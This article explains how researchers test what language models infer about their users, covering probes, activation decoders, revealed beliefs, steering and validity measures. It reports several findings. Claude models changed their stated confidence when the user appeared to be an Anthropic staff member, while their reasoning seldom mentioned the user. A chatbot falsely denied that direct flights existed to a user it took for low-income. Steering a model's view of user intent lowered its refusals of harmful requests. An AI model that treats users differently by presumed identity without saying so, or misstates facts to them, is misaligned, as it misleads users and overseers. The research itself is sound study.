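# Validating AI models' representations of their users against independent references

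## What is being checked: the person, the model's belief and the read-out

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To predict a good answer, a language model draws on everything in the conversation, including clues about the user. For example, a question about homework suggests that the user is young. Researchers call the inferences that a language model makes about its user during a conversation the *user model*, the sense used in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). Here "model" means the picture of the user, not the language model that forms it. An *attribute* is a single property, such as age, gender or country of residence, that the picture can get right or wrong.

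*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar, without naming a second currency. The model gives the rate against the euro, treating the user as French. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the model also answers "Paris" when the user asks about "the capital", and if the user mentions Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo instead, the model answers as if to someone in Japan.

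*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compared pairs of conversations on the same topics. One conversation in each pair contained subtle hints of the user's race, gender or age group, such as a food or a hobby, while the other had neutral filler in the same places. Neither named the group, and both ended with a request for five films. Hints that the user was Black and hints that the user was a child each changed the recommendations in all five models tested. Hints that the user was White changed them in none, perhaps because the models already assumed a White user, though the experiment does not settle that. The experiment shows that models draw such inferences, but it cannot show how often they would be right about real users, because another language model wrote the conversations.

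A model's beliefs about its user affect its answers, so it matters whether they are right. An assistant that correctly takes someone for a beginner can explain more, and one that has the right country can give the right prices. A stereotyped inference can lead a model to withhold things. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) set a chatbot's internal representation of the user to low socioeconomic status, and it stopped offering direct flights to Hawaii and stated that there were none. Age decides which safeguards apply. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the company uses topics, times of use and similar signals to predict whether an account's owner may be under 18, and if so moves the account into a teen version. That system judges whole accounts and is separate from what the chat model infers within a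 conversation, but it shows that errors in both directions matter. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the system took minors for adults about 12% of the time, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in teen mode. Accuracy also carries a risk, because a model that judges someone's opinions correctly is better able to tell them what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy.

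### Three quantities that can differ

Checking a user model involves a fact about the person, the AI model's belief, and an instrument's read-out. Choi and colleagues point out that earlier studies often did not separate the fact from the belief.

The person's *true attribute* is a fact about them that does not depend on the model, such as their date of birth, country of residence or degree of extraversion. Some of these facts are harder to establish than others.

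The model's *belief* about a user attribute is the value that its answers presuppose. The term doesn't imply consciousness. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that beliefs are whatever helps to explain and predict behaviour. Choi and colleagues doubt that a model's "true" internal representation of an attribute is well defined, and instead use the *revealed belief*, the value presupposed by the model's answers to follow-up requests. Beliefs also come in degrees, so a model may lean 70% towards one value and 30% towards another.

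A *read-out* is any procedure that turns the belief into a stated value. The simplest is to ask the model. Other read-outs use the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In the Llama 2 model that Chen and colleagues studied, each layer produces 5,120 of these numbers for every word or piece of a word. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict an attribute from the activations. The most common kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. An *activation decoder* is a second language model that answers questions about the first model's activations. Neither shows the belief directly. Garg (2026) notes in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe can pick up information that the model never uses in its answers.

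A model's written reasoning may not show what it believes about the user, because it can leave the user out altogether. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the name, e-mail address and occupation of a supposed user, then set tasks unrelated to that person. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's stated confidence that it would act as it had just said fell by 5 percentage points. Across the main experiment, the reasoning explicitly mentioned the user's identity in only 118 of 14,066 trials. The researchers could see only summaries of the Claude Sonnet models' reasoning in that experiment, so the full text may have mentioned the user more often.

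Suppose a woman who lives in São Paulo, Brazil, mentions the Eiffel Tower while planning a holiday. The model assumes she lives in France, so it quotes prices in euros and describes the French procedure when she asks where to renew her driving licence. When a researcher then asks the model which country she lives in, it names a third country, the United States.

The example is invented, but errors of this kind do occur. Choi and colleagues observed that models assume the United States when a request gives no hint of a country. They also found that the wording of a question can itself influence the answer. When they asked Llama 3.1 models to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, so the request was useless for finding out what the models had inferred from the conversation.

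We can therefore ask whether the read-out matches the model's belief and whether that belief is true of the person. The São Paulo user can illustrate each combination of answers.

| True country | Country the model's answers assume | Country the read-out reports | Is the read-out faithful? | Is the belief true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Brazil | Brazil | Yes | Yes |
| Brazil | France | France | Yes | No |
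| Brazil | Brazil | United States | No | Yes |
| Brazil | France | United States | No | No |
| Brazil | France | Brazil | No | No |

The bottom row is the misleading case, because a researcher who compared only the read-out with the woman's address would record a success while the model kept giving her advice for residents of France. This can happen with a probe trained on people's real attributes, since it learns whatever in the activations helps to predict the person, whether or not the model's answers depend on it. Choi and colleagues trained such a probe on users' self-reported gender, and it predicted the model's revealed belief less well than their activation decoder did.

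### Answering one question and leaving the other open

Holmov and colleagues explicitly study only faithfulness, meaning they examine who the model takes the user to be, whoever the user is. They asked three models multiple-choice questions about the user, treated the answers as the models' beliefs, and tested how well various probes could recover those answers from the activations. Probes trained on openly planted clues scored 0.98 to 0.99 (1 is perfect) on test conversations with the same sort of clues, but 0.39 to 0.43 on beliefs the models had formed from natural conversations. A read-out can therefore be almost perfect in a constructed test and still recover the model's beliefs poorly in ordinary use.

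The multiple-choice answers are themselves a read-out, so the study measures how well one read-out reproduces another. The researchers acknowledge that the beliefs may depend on how they elicited them. Even a perfect score would not show whether the models were right about the users. Averaged over all the conversations, the three models represented the user as male, European and middle-income, though with low confidence in most of these attributes. If a model applied that default to a woman in Jakarta, an accurate probe would match the model's belief but be wrong about her.

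Chen and colleagues instead compared the read-out with the person. Nineteen people talked to a chatbot while a dashboard displayed the probes' read-out of the model's beliefs about them, and the researchers checked the display against what the participants said about themselves. After six turns of conversation, the display was right 78% of the time across age, gender and education. Over all turns, accuracy was higher for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Because this comparison doesn't check the model's belief separately, a wrong entry could come from a poor probe or a mistaken model. In one case, the dashboard showed a man as female while the chatbot was recommending dresses to him, so the probe had correctly read the model's mistaken belief. The researchers saw this several times, which suggests that at least some of the errors lay in the model's beliefs. The percentages are rough because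 there were so few participants, most of them students or researchers.

A study that measures two of the three relations may leave the third undetermined. Choi and colleagues tested their decoder on PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants had also filled in a survey about themselves. For gender, the decoder agreed with the model's revealed belief in 73% of cases and with the participant's own report in 61%. The model's answers when asked directly matched the report in 56%. If the 73% and the 61% describe the same conversations, the model's belief could have been true in anywhere from 34% to 88% of them. The decoder disagreed with the belief in 27% of cases and with the report in 39%. If those cases never overlap, belief and report disagree in all 66% of them, but if the 27% fall entirely within the 39%, belief and report may disagree in as few as 12%. Narrowing the range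 requires comparing the belief with the report directly.

### Reliability and validity

That comparison needs some measurement of the person, such as a survey answer, an identity document or a score on a personality questionnaire. This measurement, which researchers check the user model against, is the *reference standard*. It can also be wrong, since people misreport their age and may fill in a questionnaire on an unusual day.

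Psychologists distinguish a measurement's *reliability*, which is how far it gives the same result when repeated, from its *validity*, which is how far it captures the property it is meant to measure. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, put the two on a single scale. They define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible. Validity is shown by agreement when the methods are as different as possible.

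A read-out can be highly reliable but have little validity. Holmov and colleagues put each multiple-choice question to the models in several layouts, varying the wording and the order of the options, and averaged the results. This guards against effects of presentation, such as a preference for whichever option comes first, but not against consistent errors. For example, a model that classified every user as a man would be perfectly reliable, because it would give the same answer in every layout.

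Campbell and Fiske divide the evidence for validity into two kinds. *Convergent validity* means that different measures of the same trait agree. If a model rates a user as highly extraverted, the user's questionnaire score and ratings by friends should tend to be high too. *Discriminant validity* means that measures of different traits do not correlate too strongly. If a supposed measure of extraversion correlates as strongly with intelligence as with extraversion, it is probably measuring something else, perhaps a general good impression of the user.

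Their reanalysis of 1930s data on schoolchildren shows that a reliable measure can still be a poor one. Classmates had rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, and the children had also taken a word-association test meant to measure the same four traits. The classmates' ratings were reliable, with coefficients between 0.74 and 0.89 (1 would be perfect consistency). Yet for each trait, the ratings correlated only 0.10 to 0.16 with the test, so the two methods barely converged. The test's own low reliability, between 0.28 and 0.42, explains only part of this. The ratings also failed to discriminate between traits. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty but only 0.13 with courtesy on the test, so the children seem to have been recording how much they liked each other.

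User models may have the same weakness. Holmov and colleagues looked for the directions in a model's internal representation that correspond to a user's good intentions, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and friendly manner. The four directions were nearly the same, with an average similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical. The models may be reducing the four attributes to one overall impression of the user, or trusting people may really be friendlier and more patient with mistakes. To find out, researchers would have to measure the four traits in the users themselves, independently of the model.

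How separate that method has to be is a question of degree, as Campbell and Fiske say of independence in general. Asking the same model two differently worded questions uses two very similar methods, so agreement between the answers is mostly evidence of reliability. A birth certificate that the model has never seen is much more separate, and comes close to an *independent reference*, a reference standard whose value and errors do not come from the model, its input or its output.

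## Reading out what a model believes about its user

Researchers read out a model's belief about its user in four main ways. They ask the model directly, infer the belief from its answers to other requests, or analyze its activations (the numbers inside the model) with a probe or an activation decoder. The first two methods only require sending the model text, so anyone can try them on a commercial model such as GPT or Claude. Probes and decoders require access to the activations, which outsiders have only if the developer has released the model for download.

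### Asking the model

The simplest way to read out a model's belief about its user is to add a question to the end of the conversation, such as "What gender do you think I am?" The model can reply in its own words, and a second language model then usually sorts the reply into a category. Alternatively, the researcher can label the possible answers A, B and C and compare the probabilities the model gives to each letter coming next, which show how strongly it favours each answer. Holmov and colleagues preferred multiple choice because a model that answers freely may refuse, hedge or name a value not on the list.

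Even when a model is given a list of options, its answer can conceal what it has inferred. Choi and colleagues, whose study the research organisation Transluce published in November 2025, questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, one with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) and one with 70 billion. The conversations came from PRISM, whose survey covers gender, age, region, employment and marital status. The 56% agreement between direct answers and self-reported gender came from the smaller model. The larger model's answers matched the survey 26% of the time when it replied freely, and only 6% with multiple choice. Guessing at random between "male" and "female" would be right about half the time, so the larger model was probably avoiding both answers. The researchers note that gender is a controversial thing for a model to comment on, and suggest that asking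 may become less reliable as models become more capable. Two models from one family are weak evidence for such a trend.

Asking a model what it believes about its user can also prompt an inference it had not made before. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that a question lets the model go back over the whole conversation and combine clues it had not combined while answering. They were studying whether models realise they are being tested, but the same applies to beliefs about users. Suppose a model has recommended shops in Paris to a woman from São Paulo. When she asks where it thinks she lives, it may infer "Brazil" from three scattered remarks. The answer would be correct, but the model would not have based its recommendation on that belief.

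A model that rarely mentions its user's identity in its reasoning may still state it when asked. When Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the names and occupations of famous people and asked what it knew about the user, it recalled specific achievements for 61% to 71% of them. They also tested 24 models from six families, and 22 stated lower confidence when the user appeared to be Amanda Askell than when the user appeared to be an ordinary person with a Gmail address. The Chinese model GLM-4.6 mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning texts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, but the newest GPT and Claude models tested did so in under 3%. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception to these low rates, at 63%.

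### Inferring the belief from follow-up requests

Choi and colleagues' revealed belief can be measured even when the model refuses to talk about the user. The researcher adds a request that the model can answer well only by assuming a value for the attribute. "Where can I go to renew my driver's license?" works for country, and a question about what to wear to a friend's wedding works for gender. The model writes several answers. A second language model, GPT-4.1-mini in this study, reads each answer and chooses the value that the answer presupposes, with "none of the above" among the options. An answer that recommends a dress counts towards "female".

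The judging model makes this choice several times with the options in different orders, and the average of its probabilities is the revealed belief. For the PRISM conversations, the target model wrote ten answers to each request and the judging model rated each answer with the options in six orders, so each belief was an average of 60 ratings.

The weak point of this method is that the request can create the belief it is supposed to reveal. The clearest case is the request for a story about the user, which nearly always produced a story about a woman. When a conversation holds only faint clues about the user, the model's storytelling habits seem to determine the main character's gender. Sending the same request with no conversation before it would test this. If the model still writes about a woman, the request is responsible.

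On PRISM, the researchers found only two neutral requests, one for a Wikipedia-style fact box about the user and one for an imaginary obituary, and these were neutral only for gender in the smaller model. Every request they tried for the larger model or for other attributes was heavily biased. They kept a conversation only if both requests pointed to the same gender. This guards against the quirks of either request, but it discards conversations in which the model had no settled belief, so the published figures describe the clearer cases.

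The judge can make mistakes too. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o label recommended films by the social group people associate them with, and reported an agreement of 0.8 with a human annotator. Most disagreements were about whether a film was specifically for adults or for no particular group. What an answer implies about its reader can be just as debatable.

### Training a probe

To train a probe, the researcher collects conversations, labels each with a value of the attribute, and records the model's activations at a fixed layer and fixed token positions. Choi and colleagues used the middle layer at the last five tokens before the reply (a token is a word or piece of a word). These tokens make up a formatting marker that is the same in every conversation, so any differences in the activations come from what the model read earlier.

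In symbols, a probe for an attribute with two values turns the activations h₁, h₂ and so on into a score s and then a probability p:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives a probability p of 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is high for conversations with one label and low for those with the other. The researcher then tests the probe on conversations left out of training.

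What a probe learns depends on its labels. Suppose some women ask a chatbot about carpentry and it takes them for men. The model's activations may still carry traces of vocabulary or punctuation that are more common among women, even if those traces don't affect its answers. If the labels give the users' true gender, training rewards the probe for using those traces to report "female". That output matches the users' gender but misreports the model's belief, since the model still treats them as men. Labels taken from the model's own answers would reward the probe for reporting "male".

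This would explain why Choi and colleagues' probe for self-reported gender predicted the revealed belief less well than their decoder did, even though the probe was trained on PRISM conversations and the decoder only on artificial data. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the probe was given only five tokens and the decoder was given the user's whole message.

Holmov and colleagues compared probes of the same type trained on different data. Probes trained on the model's own beliefs in natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on beliefs formed in such conversations, compared with about 0.4 for probes trained on planted clues. The probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.58 to 0.72 on the planted clues. The two sets of probes differed in both training conversations and labels, so the labels may not explain the whole gain. Still, a researcher who wants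 to know what a model believes in ordinary use should train the probe on ordinary conversations, with the model's beliefs as labels.

Probes are also limited because each covers a single attribute and often a single format. Choi and colleagues trained probes on their artificial data and tested them on conversations in other formats, where the probes did worse than a decoder trained on the same kind of data.

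### Training an activation decoder

Unlike a probe, a single activation decoder can cover many attributes. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced the method for training one. A language model normally converts each token of its input text into a list of numbers. A decoder is a language model that receives a question as text and, in place of some of these lists, activations from another model, called the target.

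To make training examples, Pan and colleagues gave the target an instruction, such as to be a pirate, followed by an everyday question, such as what colour the sky is, and recorded its activations. Another language model wrote questions and answers about the target's behaviour, for example that its goal was to sail the Seven Seas. They trained a copy of the target, the decoder, to answer these questions from the activations. In some examples they left out the activations for the instruction, because the decoder could otherwise have learned simply to repeat it. The activations for the everyday question still carry traces of the instruction, because the target processed the question with the instruction in its context.

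Choi and colleagues adapted the method to users. They assembled 80 attributes with 3 to 20 values each, and generated many artificial examples. Each example contained a note to the model about its user and a request whose answer depends on that note. In one example, the note described the user as exercising a few times a month, and the user wanted to know how many calories to eat per day.

The label has to describe what the model believes, but the model's answer may not take a note about the user into account. The researchers therefore measured the revealed belief for every pair and applied two conditions. The value in the note had to be the most probable one, and its probability had to be more than one percentage point above the baseline, which is the probability the model gives that value without a note. The second condition is needed because if a model already assumes an American user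 80% of the time by default, an answer written for an American does not show that the note had any effect.

About 79,000 of 399,000 pairs passed the filter for the smaller model, and 110,000 of 422,000 for the larger. The rejected pairs included badly written examples as well as ones where the model's belief differed from the note. Two stronger models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, checked the remaining pairs again and wrote the questions and answers for training. The decoder received activations only from the user's request, never from the note. Decoders trained without the filter were consistently worse at reading beliefs.

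#### How well the decoder matched the belief

Choi and colleagues use *consistency* for the agreement between a decoder's answers and the revealed belief. They measured it on six attributes held out of the training data, including gender, age group and marital status. They also measured it on 4,000 self-descriptions that language models wrote around stereotypes of a gender, country, occupation or religion, such as a user who can't start the day without kimchi stew. Decoders with no training on an attribute did about as well as or better than asking the model freely, except on country, occupation and religion in the self-descriptions.

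PRISM was the hardest test, because real people give subtler clues. In the smaller model, the decoder matched participants' self-reported gender 61% of the time, 5 percentage points more than asking the model directly. In the larger model, it matched 47% of the time, compared with 26% and 6% for the two ways of asking. Since a coin toss would match about half the time, 61% is modest and 47% is no better than chance. The larger model's figure could reflect a poor decoder or a model that is often wrong about its users. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no usable follow-up request to reveal what that model believed.

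#### Where decoders go wrong

A decoder is itself a language model, so it can make its own inferences about the user. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with invented people. The researchers taught a Llama model facts about these people, such as their country and favourite food, and then questioned a decoder that had never seen the facts. When the facts fitted the stereotypes attached to each name, the decoder gave the right country 72% of the time. It was evidently guessing from the names, because its accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts among the names, even though the Llama model had learned the shuffled facts.

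In the reverse experiment, Li and colleagues trained the decoder, but not the target, on the facts. The decoder then gave the correct favourite food 45% of the time while reading the activations of a model that had no information about these people.

A decoder may infer a user's traits itself instead of reading out the target model's belief, which is a serious problem for studying user models. Given the activations from a message about the Eiffel Tower, for example, a decoder could recover the topic and infer that the user is French. Because it starts as a copy of the target, it will often reach the same conclusion as the target and so pass a consistency test. Li and colleagues show that agreement with the target is not enough to establish that a decoder is reading the target's belief. However, they studied facts that a model had memorised, using decoders with general training, so their results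 don't show how often this problem occurs with beliefs about users.

Decoders also invent details. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced this with better training data, but it still happened frequently. Some decoders answered "No" to most yes-or-no questions regardless of the content. On one such task, a decoder was right exactly half the time, although the probabilities behind its answers separated the true cases from the false ones quite well. Repeating a question and accepting only consistent answers improves accuracy. When a decoder had to name a secret word, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Accepting a word only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed raised this to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold.

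A model may also hold a belief about its user that a decoder fails to report. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes information present in the activations from information a decoder can put into words, and describes decoders with blind spots for particular concepts.

The wording of a question also matters because it can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, found that simple rewordings raised or lowered their decoders' scores by about 10%. Their main method avoids questions by training two models together, one that describes an activation in words and one that tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, and the trained pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

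The researchers used this method on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as a native Russian speaker, long before the model began its reply. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. Nobody had mentioned Russian to the describing model, so the finding did not come from a leading question. The descriptions contain invented details, and the researchers put more trust in general themes and in claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.

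### Changing the belief to see whether the answers change

A read-out can match a model's answers even when it relies on information the model doesn't use to produce them. To test for this, researchers change the belief inside the model and check whether its answers change to match, a technique known as *steering*.

Choi and colleagues call this test *control*. Suppose a decoder reports that the model takes its user to be Swiss, and the researchers want to change this to Lebanese. They write ten questions about the user with "Lebanon" as the answer. They calculate how each activation would have to change to make the decoder more likely to give that answer, and adjust the activations in 20 small steps. They then put the altered activations back into the target model and check whether it responds as if to someone in Lebanon.

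How much the target's behaviour changed depended on which activations the decoder read. With a decoder that read every layer, the target's answers generally changed as intended. With one that read a single middle layer, the decoder's report switched to the new value but the target's behaviour changed much less. The two kinds of decoder had been about equally good at reading beliefs. A decoder trained on Pan and colleagues' more general data was also nearly perfect on the stereotyped self-descriptions but considerably worse at controlling the target's behaviour. A decoder's accuracy at reading beliefs therefore does not show that it relies on the same features as the model.

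A second experiment changed the model without using the decoder. The researchers found individual units in the network, called neurons, that strongly influenced which country the model assumed. There were 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. Turning up a country's neurons moved both the model's answers and the decoder's report towards that country, although the decoder had never trained on such changes. This is some evidence that the decoder doesn't only guess from the text, because the user's words stayed the same and a decoder that relied on them alone would have kept reporting the original country.

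Researchers can also use a probe to steer a model, by shifting the model's activations in the direction that the probe's weights define. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues report that steering this way affected the answers to 120 requests in the same way as stating the attribute in the prompt.

Holmov and colleagues designed a read-out that can also be used for steering. They compressed the model's activations into 128 numbers, chosen so that a copy of the model that had not seen the conversation would give the same answers about the user after receiving them. In Llama 3.1, shifting these numbers towards a different value of one attribute changed 78% of the answers about that attribute, compared with 21% for the same procedure on the uncompressed activations and 13% for a random shift. Shifting the 128 numbers also changed an average of 37% of the answers about the other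 12 attributes.

These beliefs can also affect whether a model refuses harmful requests. When Holmov and colleagues shifted the model's view of its user from malicious to well-meaning, its refusal rate on the same set of harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%. Shifting its view of the user's gender had about as little effect as a random change. The experiment can't show that perceived intent alone caused the drop, because the shifts had large side effects and the directions for good intentions, trust and friendliness are nearly the same.

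Adding a belief shows that it can change a model's answers, but removing one comes closer to showing that the model relied on it in the original conversation. Yan and colleagues took the difference in activations between paired conversations with and without hints about the user's group. Where the hints clearly changed the model's film recommendations, larger differences in activations generally went with larger changes in the films, with correlations of up to 0.87. Removing the direction of this difference while the model was writing partly reduced the hints' influence, often by more than telling the model to ignore demographics did. When a conversation contained hints about two attributes, the researchers could remove the influence of one and leave the other intact only for some models and attributes.

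### When the user changes partway through

A model's belief about its user can change from one message to the next, so a read-out describes the belief at one point in a conversation. An informal experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model tested how quickly the belief changes when someone else takes over the keyboard. Another language model wrote the conversations, which had five user messages each, the first two from one age group and the last three from another. In one set the change was announced, for instance by a mother taking over from a child who had to go to bed. In the other set it was not, as when a child's questions about a teddy bear were followed by a memo about project deadlines.

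When a new user took over a conversation, a probe for age group reflected the change almost at once if it was announced, and within about two exchanges otherwise. But in ordinary single-user conversations, the model mostly answered "child" when asked directly for the user's age group, regardless of who was writing. Steering the model towards the correct age group made its answers more accurate.

The probe may have reacted quickly because the model revised its belief about the user, or only because the topic changed, since the probe was trained on artificial conversations in which children and adults discuss different things. Following up with a request unrelated to either topic, such as for a film to watch that evening, would help show whether the model's answers had changed too.

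## What a high probe score shows and does not show

In 2024, Chen and colleagues reported that probes on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 could classify a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy. They took this as evidence that the chatbot has a user model. Other researchers have since reanalysed the study's conversations and rebuilt its probes on newer models, which clarifies what the scores establish.

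The researchers found no suitable collection of real conversations with labelled users, so they had two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 itself, write both sides of 13,900 conversations. In each request, they assigned the imaginary user a value, such as male or female, and added an instruction like "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." The assigned value became the label. The labels covered four age groups, two genders, and three levels each of education and socioeconomic status. The researchers also tried including non-binary users but dropped them because the conversations and the resulting probes did not separate gender identity from sexual orientation.

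They then gave each conversation to Llama 2, added an unfinished sentence in the chatbot's voice ("I think the gender of this user is"), and trained a *reading probe* on the activations at that sentence's last token. They trained one for every layer on 80% of the conversations and tested it on the other 20%. Accuracy in the best layer was 0.98 for age, 0.94 for gender, 0.96 for education and 0.97 for socioeconomic status. A second set, the *control probes*, used the activations at the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence, and scored 0.91 to 0.96.

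### Synthetic users as a reference standard

A synthetic user has no age or other attributes apart from those in the instruction, so its labels can't be misreported the way survey answers can. The only doubt is whether the model that wrote the conversation followed the instruction. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 guess the attributes from the conversations, its guesses matched the labels in 88% of cases for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. GPT-4 could rarely determine education unless the user had stated it.

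But these labels are weak evidence about real people. The model that wrote the conversations had to make the user's gender visible, and could only do so by drawing on what it associates with men and women. A real woman who wants help with a spreadsheet isn't trying to show her gender. A probe that scores 0.94 on these conversations has learned to distinguish between a language model's portrayals of women and men. If the model under study has picked up the same stereotypes from similar training text, its representations of users will match the labels even where the stereotypes are false.

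Synthetic conversations also carry traces of how the simulated user was made. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) tested this with language models trained to play the user, each on a different collection of conversations. It reports that a classifier could tell which of two collections a simulated user had learned from in 62.9% to 91.5% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The simulated users had the same aims and talked to the same assistant, so the differences lay in how they wrote. Real conversations are harder to work with in other ways too. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that human judges rejected or doubted far more of the attributes a system extracted from real conversations than from synthetic ones.

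Probes do much worse when both the conversations and the labels come from real people. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained probes on two open models, a Gemma and a Llama, to predict what participants had reported about themselves. It scored the probes from 0 to 100 with macro F1, which combines the share of a group's members that the probe finds with the share of its picks that are correct, then averages over the groups. The best probes scored about 40 when choosing among all the groups in the data and about 70 when choosing between two groups of equal size, where guessing would score about 50. Many participants may have written nothing that revealed the attribute, so these low scores don't show that the models form poor beliefs.

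Chen and colleagues tested their gender probes on real writing by pasting five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users into messages to Llama 2. Annotators had taken each user's gender from the short tags that some users display beside their names. The reading probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for men and for women) of 0.85. Much of what it had learned from invented users therefore carried over to real ones. The control probe reached only 0.70. People who display their gender may also mention it more often in their comments, which would make them easier to classify than most chatbot users.

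The dashboard study came closest to ordinary use, since its 19 participants asked for advice on a party outfit, a trip or an exercise plan. The dashboard was 78% accurate after six turns, but the participants were alike in education and age. All 19 had at least a college degree, and 17 were between 18 and 34, while the dashboard's "adult" category ran from 18 to 64. A display that showed everyone as a college-educated adult woman would have been right about education for all 19 and about gender for 11. If the two oldest participants were under 65, it would have averaged 86% across the three attributes. The 78% is therefore not evidence that the probes could tell the participants apart.

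Of the six women who had more than four turns of conversation, the dashboard showed three as men. One had asked for camping ideas, one had said she didn't own any dresses, and one had mentioned enjoying outdoor activities. These errors fit gender stereotypes, which could have come from the probe's training data or from the model itself.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

If the wording of a conversation gives the user's gender away, a probe can score well without the model having worked anything out. Garg proposed a way to measure this in October 2026. The *floor* is the best score that a simple, restricted description of the input allows, such as a count of its words. The *ceiling* is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and only a score within it can show that the model represents more than the simple description provides. The share of the headroom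 that a probe recovers is

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A U of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple description, a negative U means it does worse, and a U of 1 means it recovers everything the input allows.

For a numerical target T, such as a city's latitude, the scores are values of R², the proportion of the variation in T that a prediction accounts for. With O for the restricted description and I for the full input, the two reference points are

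floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T) is the variance of T, and E[Var(T | O)] is the average variance that remains once O is known. For categories such as gender, accuracy replaces R².

Garg first tried the method on small models trained to combine the results of several scientific studies, a task where the ceiling and the floor can both be calculated exactly. On a new kind of data, a probe's score for a quantity the model needs fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data contained less information about that quantity. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so U barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.82. On both kinds of data, the model recovered about four-fifths of what was available beyond the floor.

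For user attributes, Garg used the synthetic conversations that Chen's team had released. The restricted description consisted of counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters, with extra weight for those that occur in few conversations. A simple classifier trained on these counts, without a language model, did about as well as the probes.

| Attribute | Guessing the most common value | Floor from word and letter counts (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe | U for the reading probe |
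|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | −0.24 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

Gender leaves the most headroom. Nobody knows the true ceiling for these conversations, so Garg sets it to 1, the highest possible accuracy. With the rounded figures in the table,

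U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25

The published U of 0.27 comes from unrounded figures. It is too uncertain to show that the model contributes a quarter of what the wording leaves open. A difference of 0.02 is about ten of the 480 conversations in the test set, and moving the floor to the ends of its 95% interval gives a U anywhere from 0 to 0.45. U also depends on the ceiling. If one conversation in ten held no clue to gender, even a perfect reader could only guess in those cases, so the ceiling would be 0.95 and U would be 0.67. When the headroom is this small, Garg recommends comparing the probe with the floor directly. All four reading probes lie within the floor's 95% interval.

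The clues are in what the imaginary user writes. A classifier given only the user's side of the conversation scored 0.91 to 0.98, about the same as with both sides. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama 2's, its scores fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. Garg concluded that part of the clue is the writing style of the model that generated the conversations. This fits the results for age and socioeconomic status, where a classifier trained on Llama 2's own conversations did better, at 0.93 and 0.97. It fits gender less well, because that classifier scored only 0.77. Llama 2's conversations may have contained weaker clues to gender.

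Chen and colleagues found that their probes were more accurate in deeper layers. They offered this as evidence that the probes were not only picking up the raw text, since they thought a probe of the raw text would not show such a rise. But a reading probe is applied only to the last token of a sentence that is nearly the same in every conversation. Information about the user's words reaches that token through successive layers, so accuracy would rise with depth even if the model passed the clues along without inferring anything from them.

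The probe scores therefore don't show whether Llama 2 has a user model or only represents the wording of the conversations. A model with a confident estimate of each user's gender would produce the same scores, because the wording makes gender easy to identify, both for the model and for a method based on word counts. As Garg notes, testing for a user model would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

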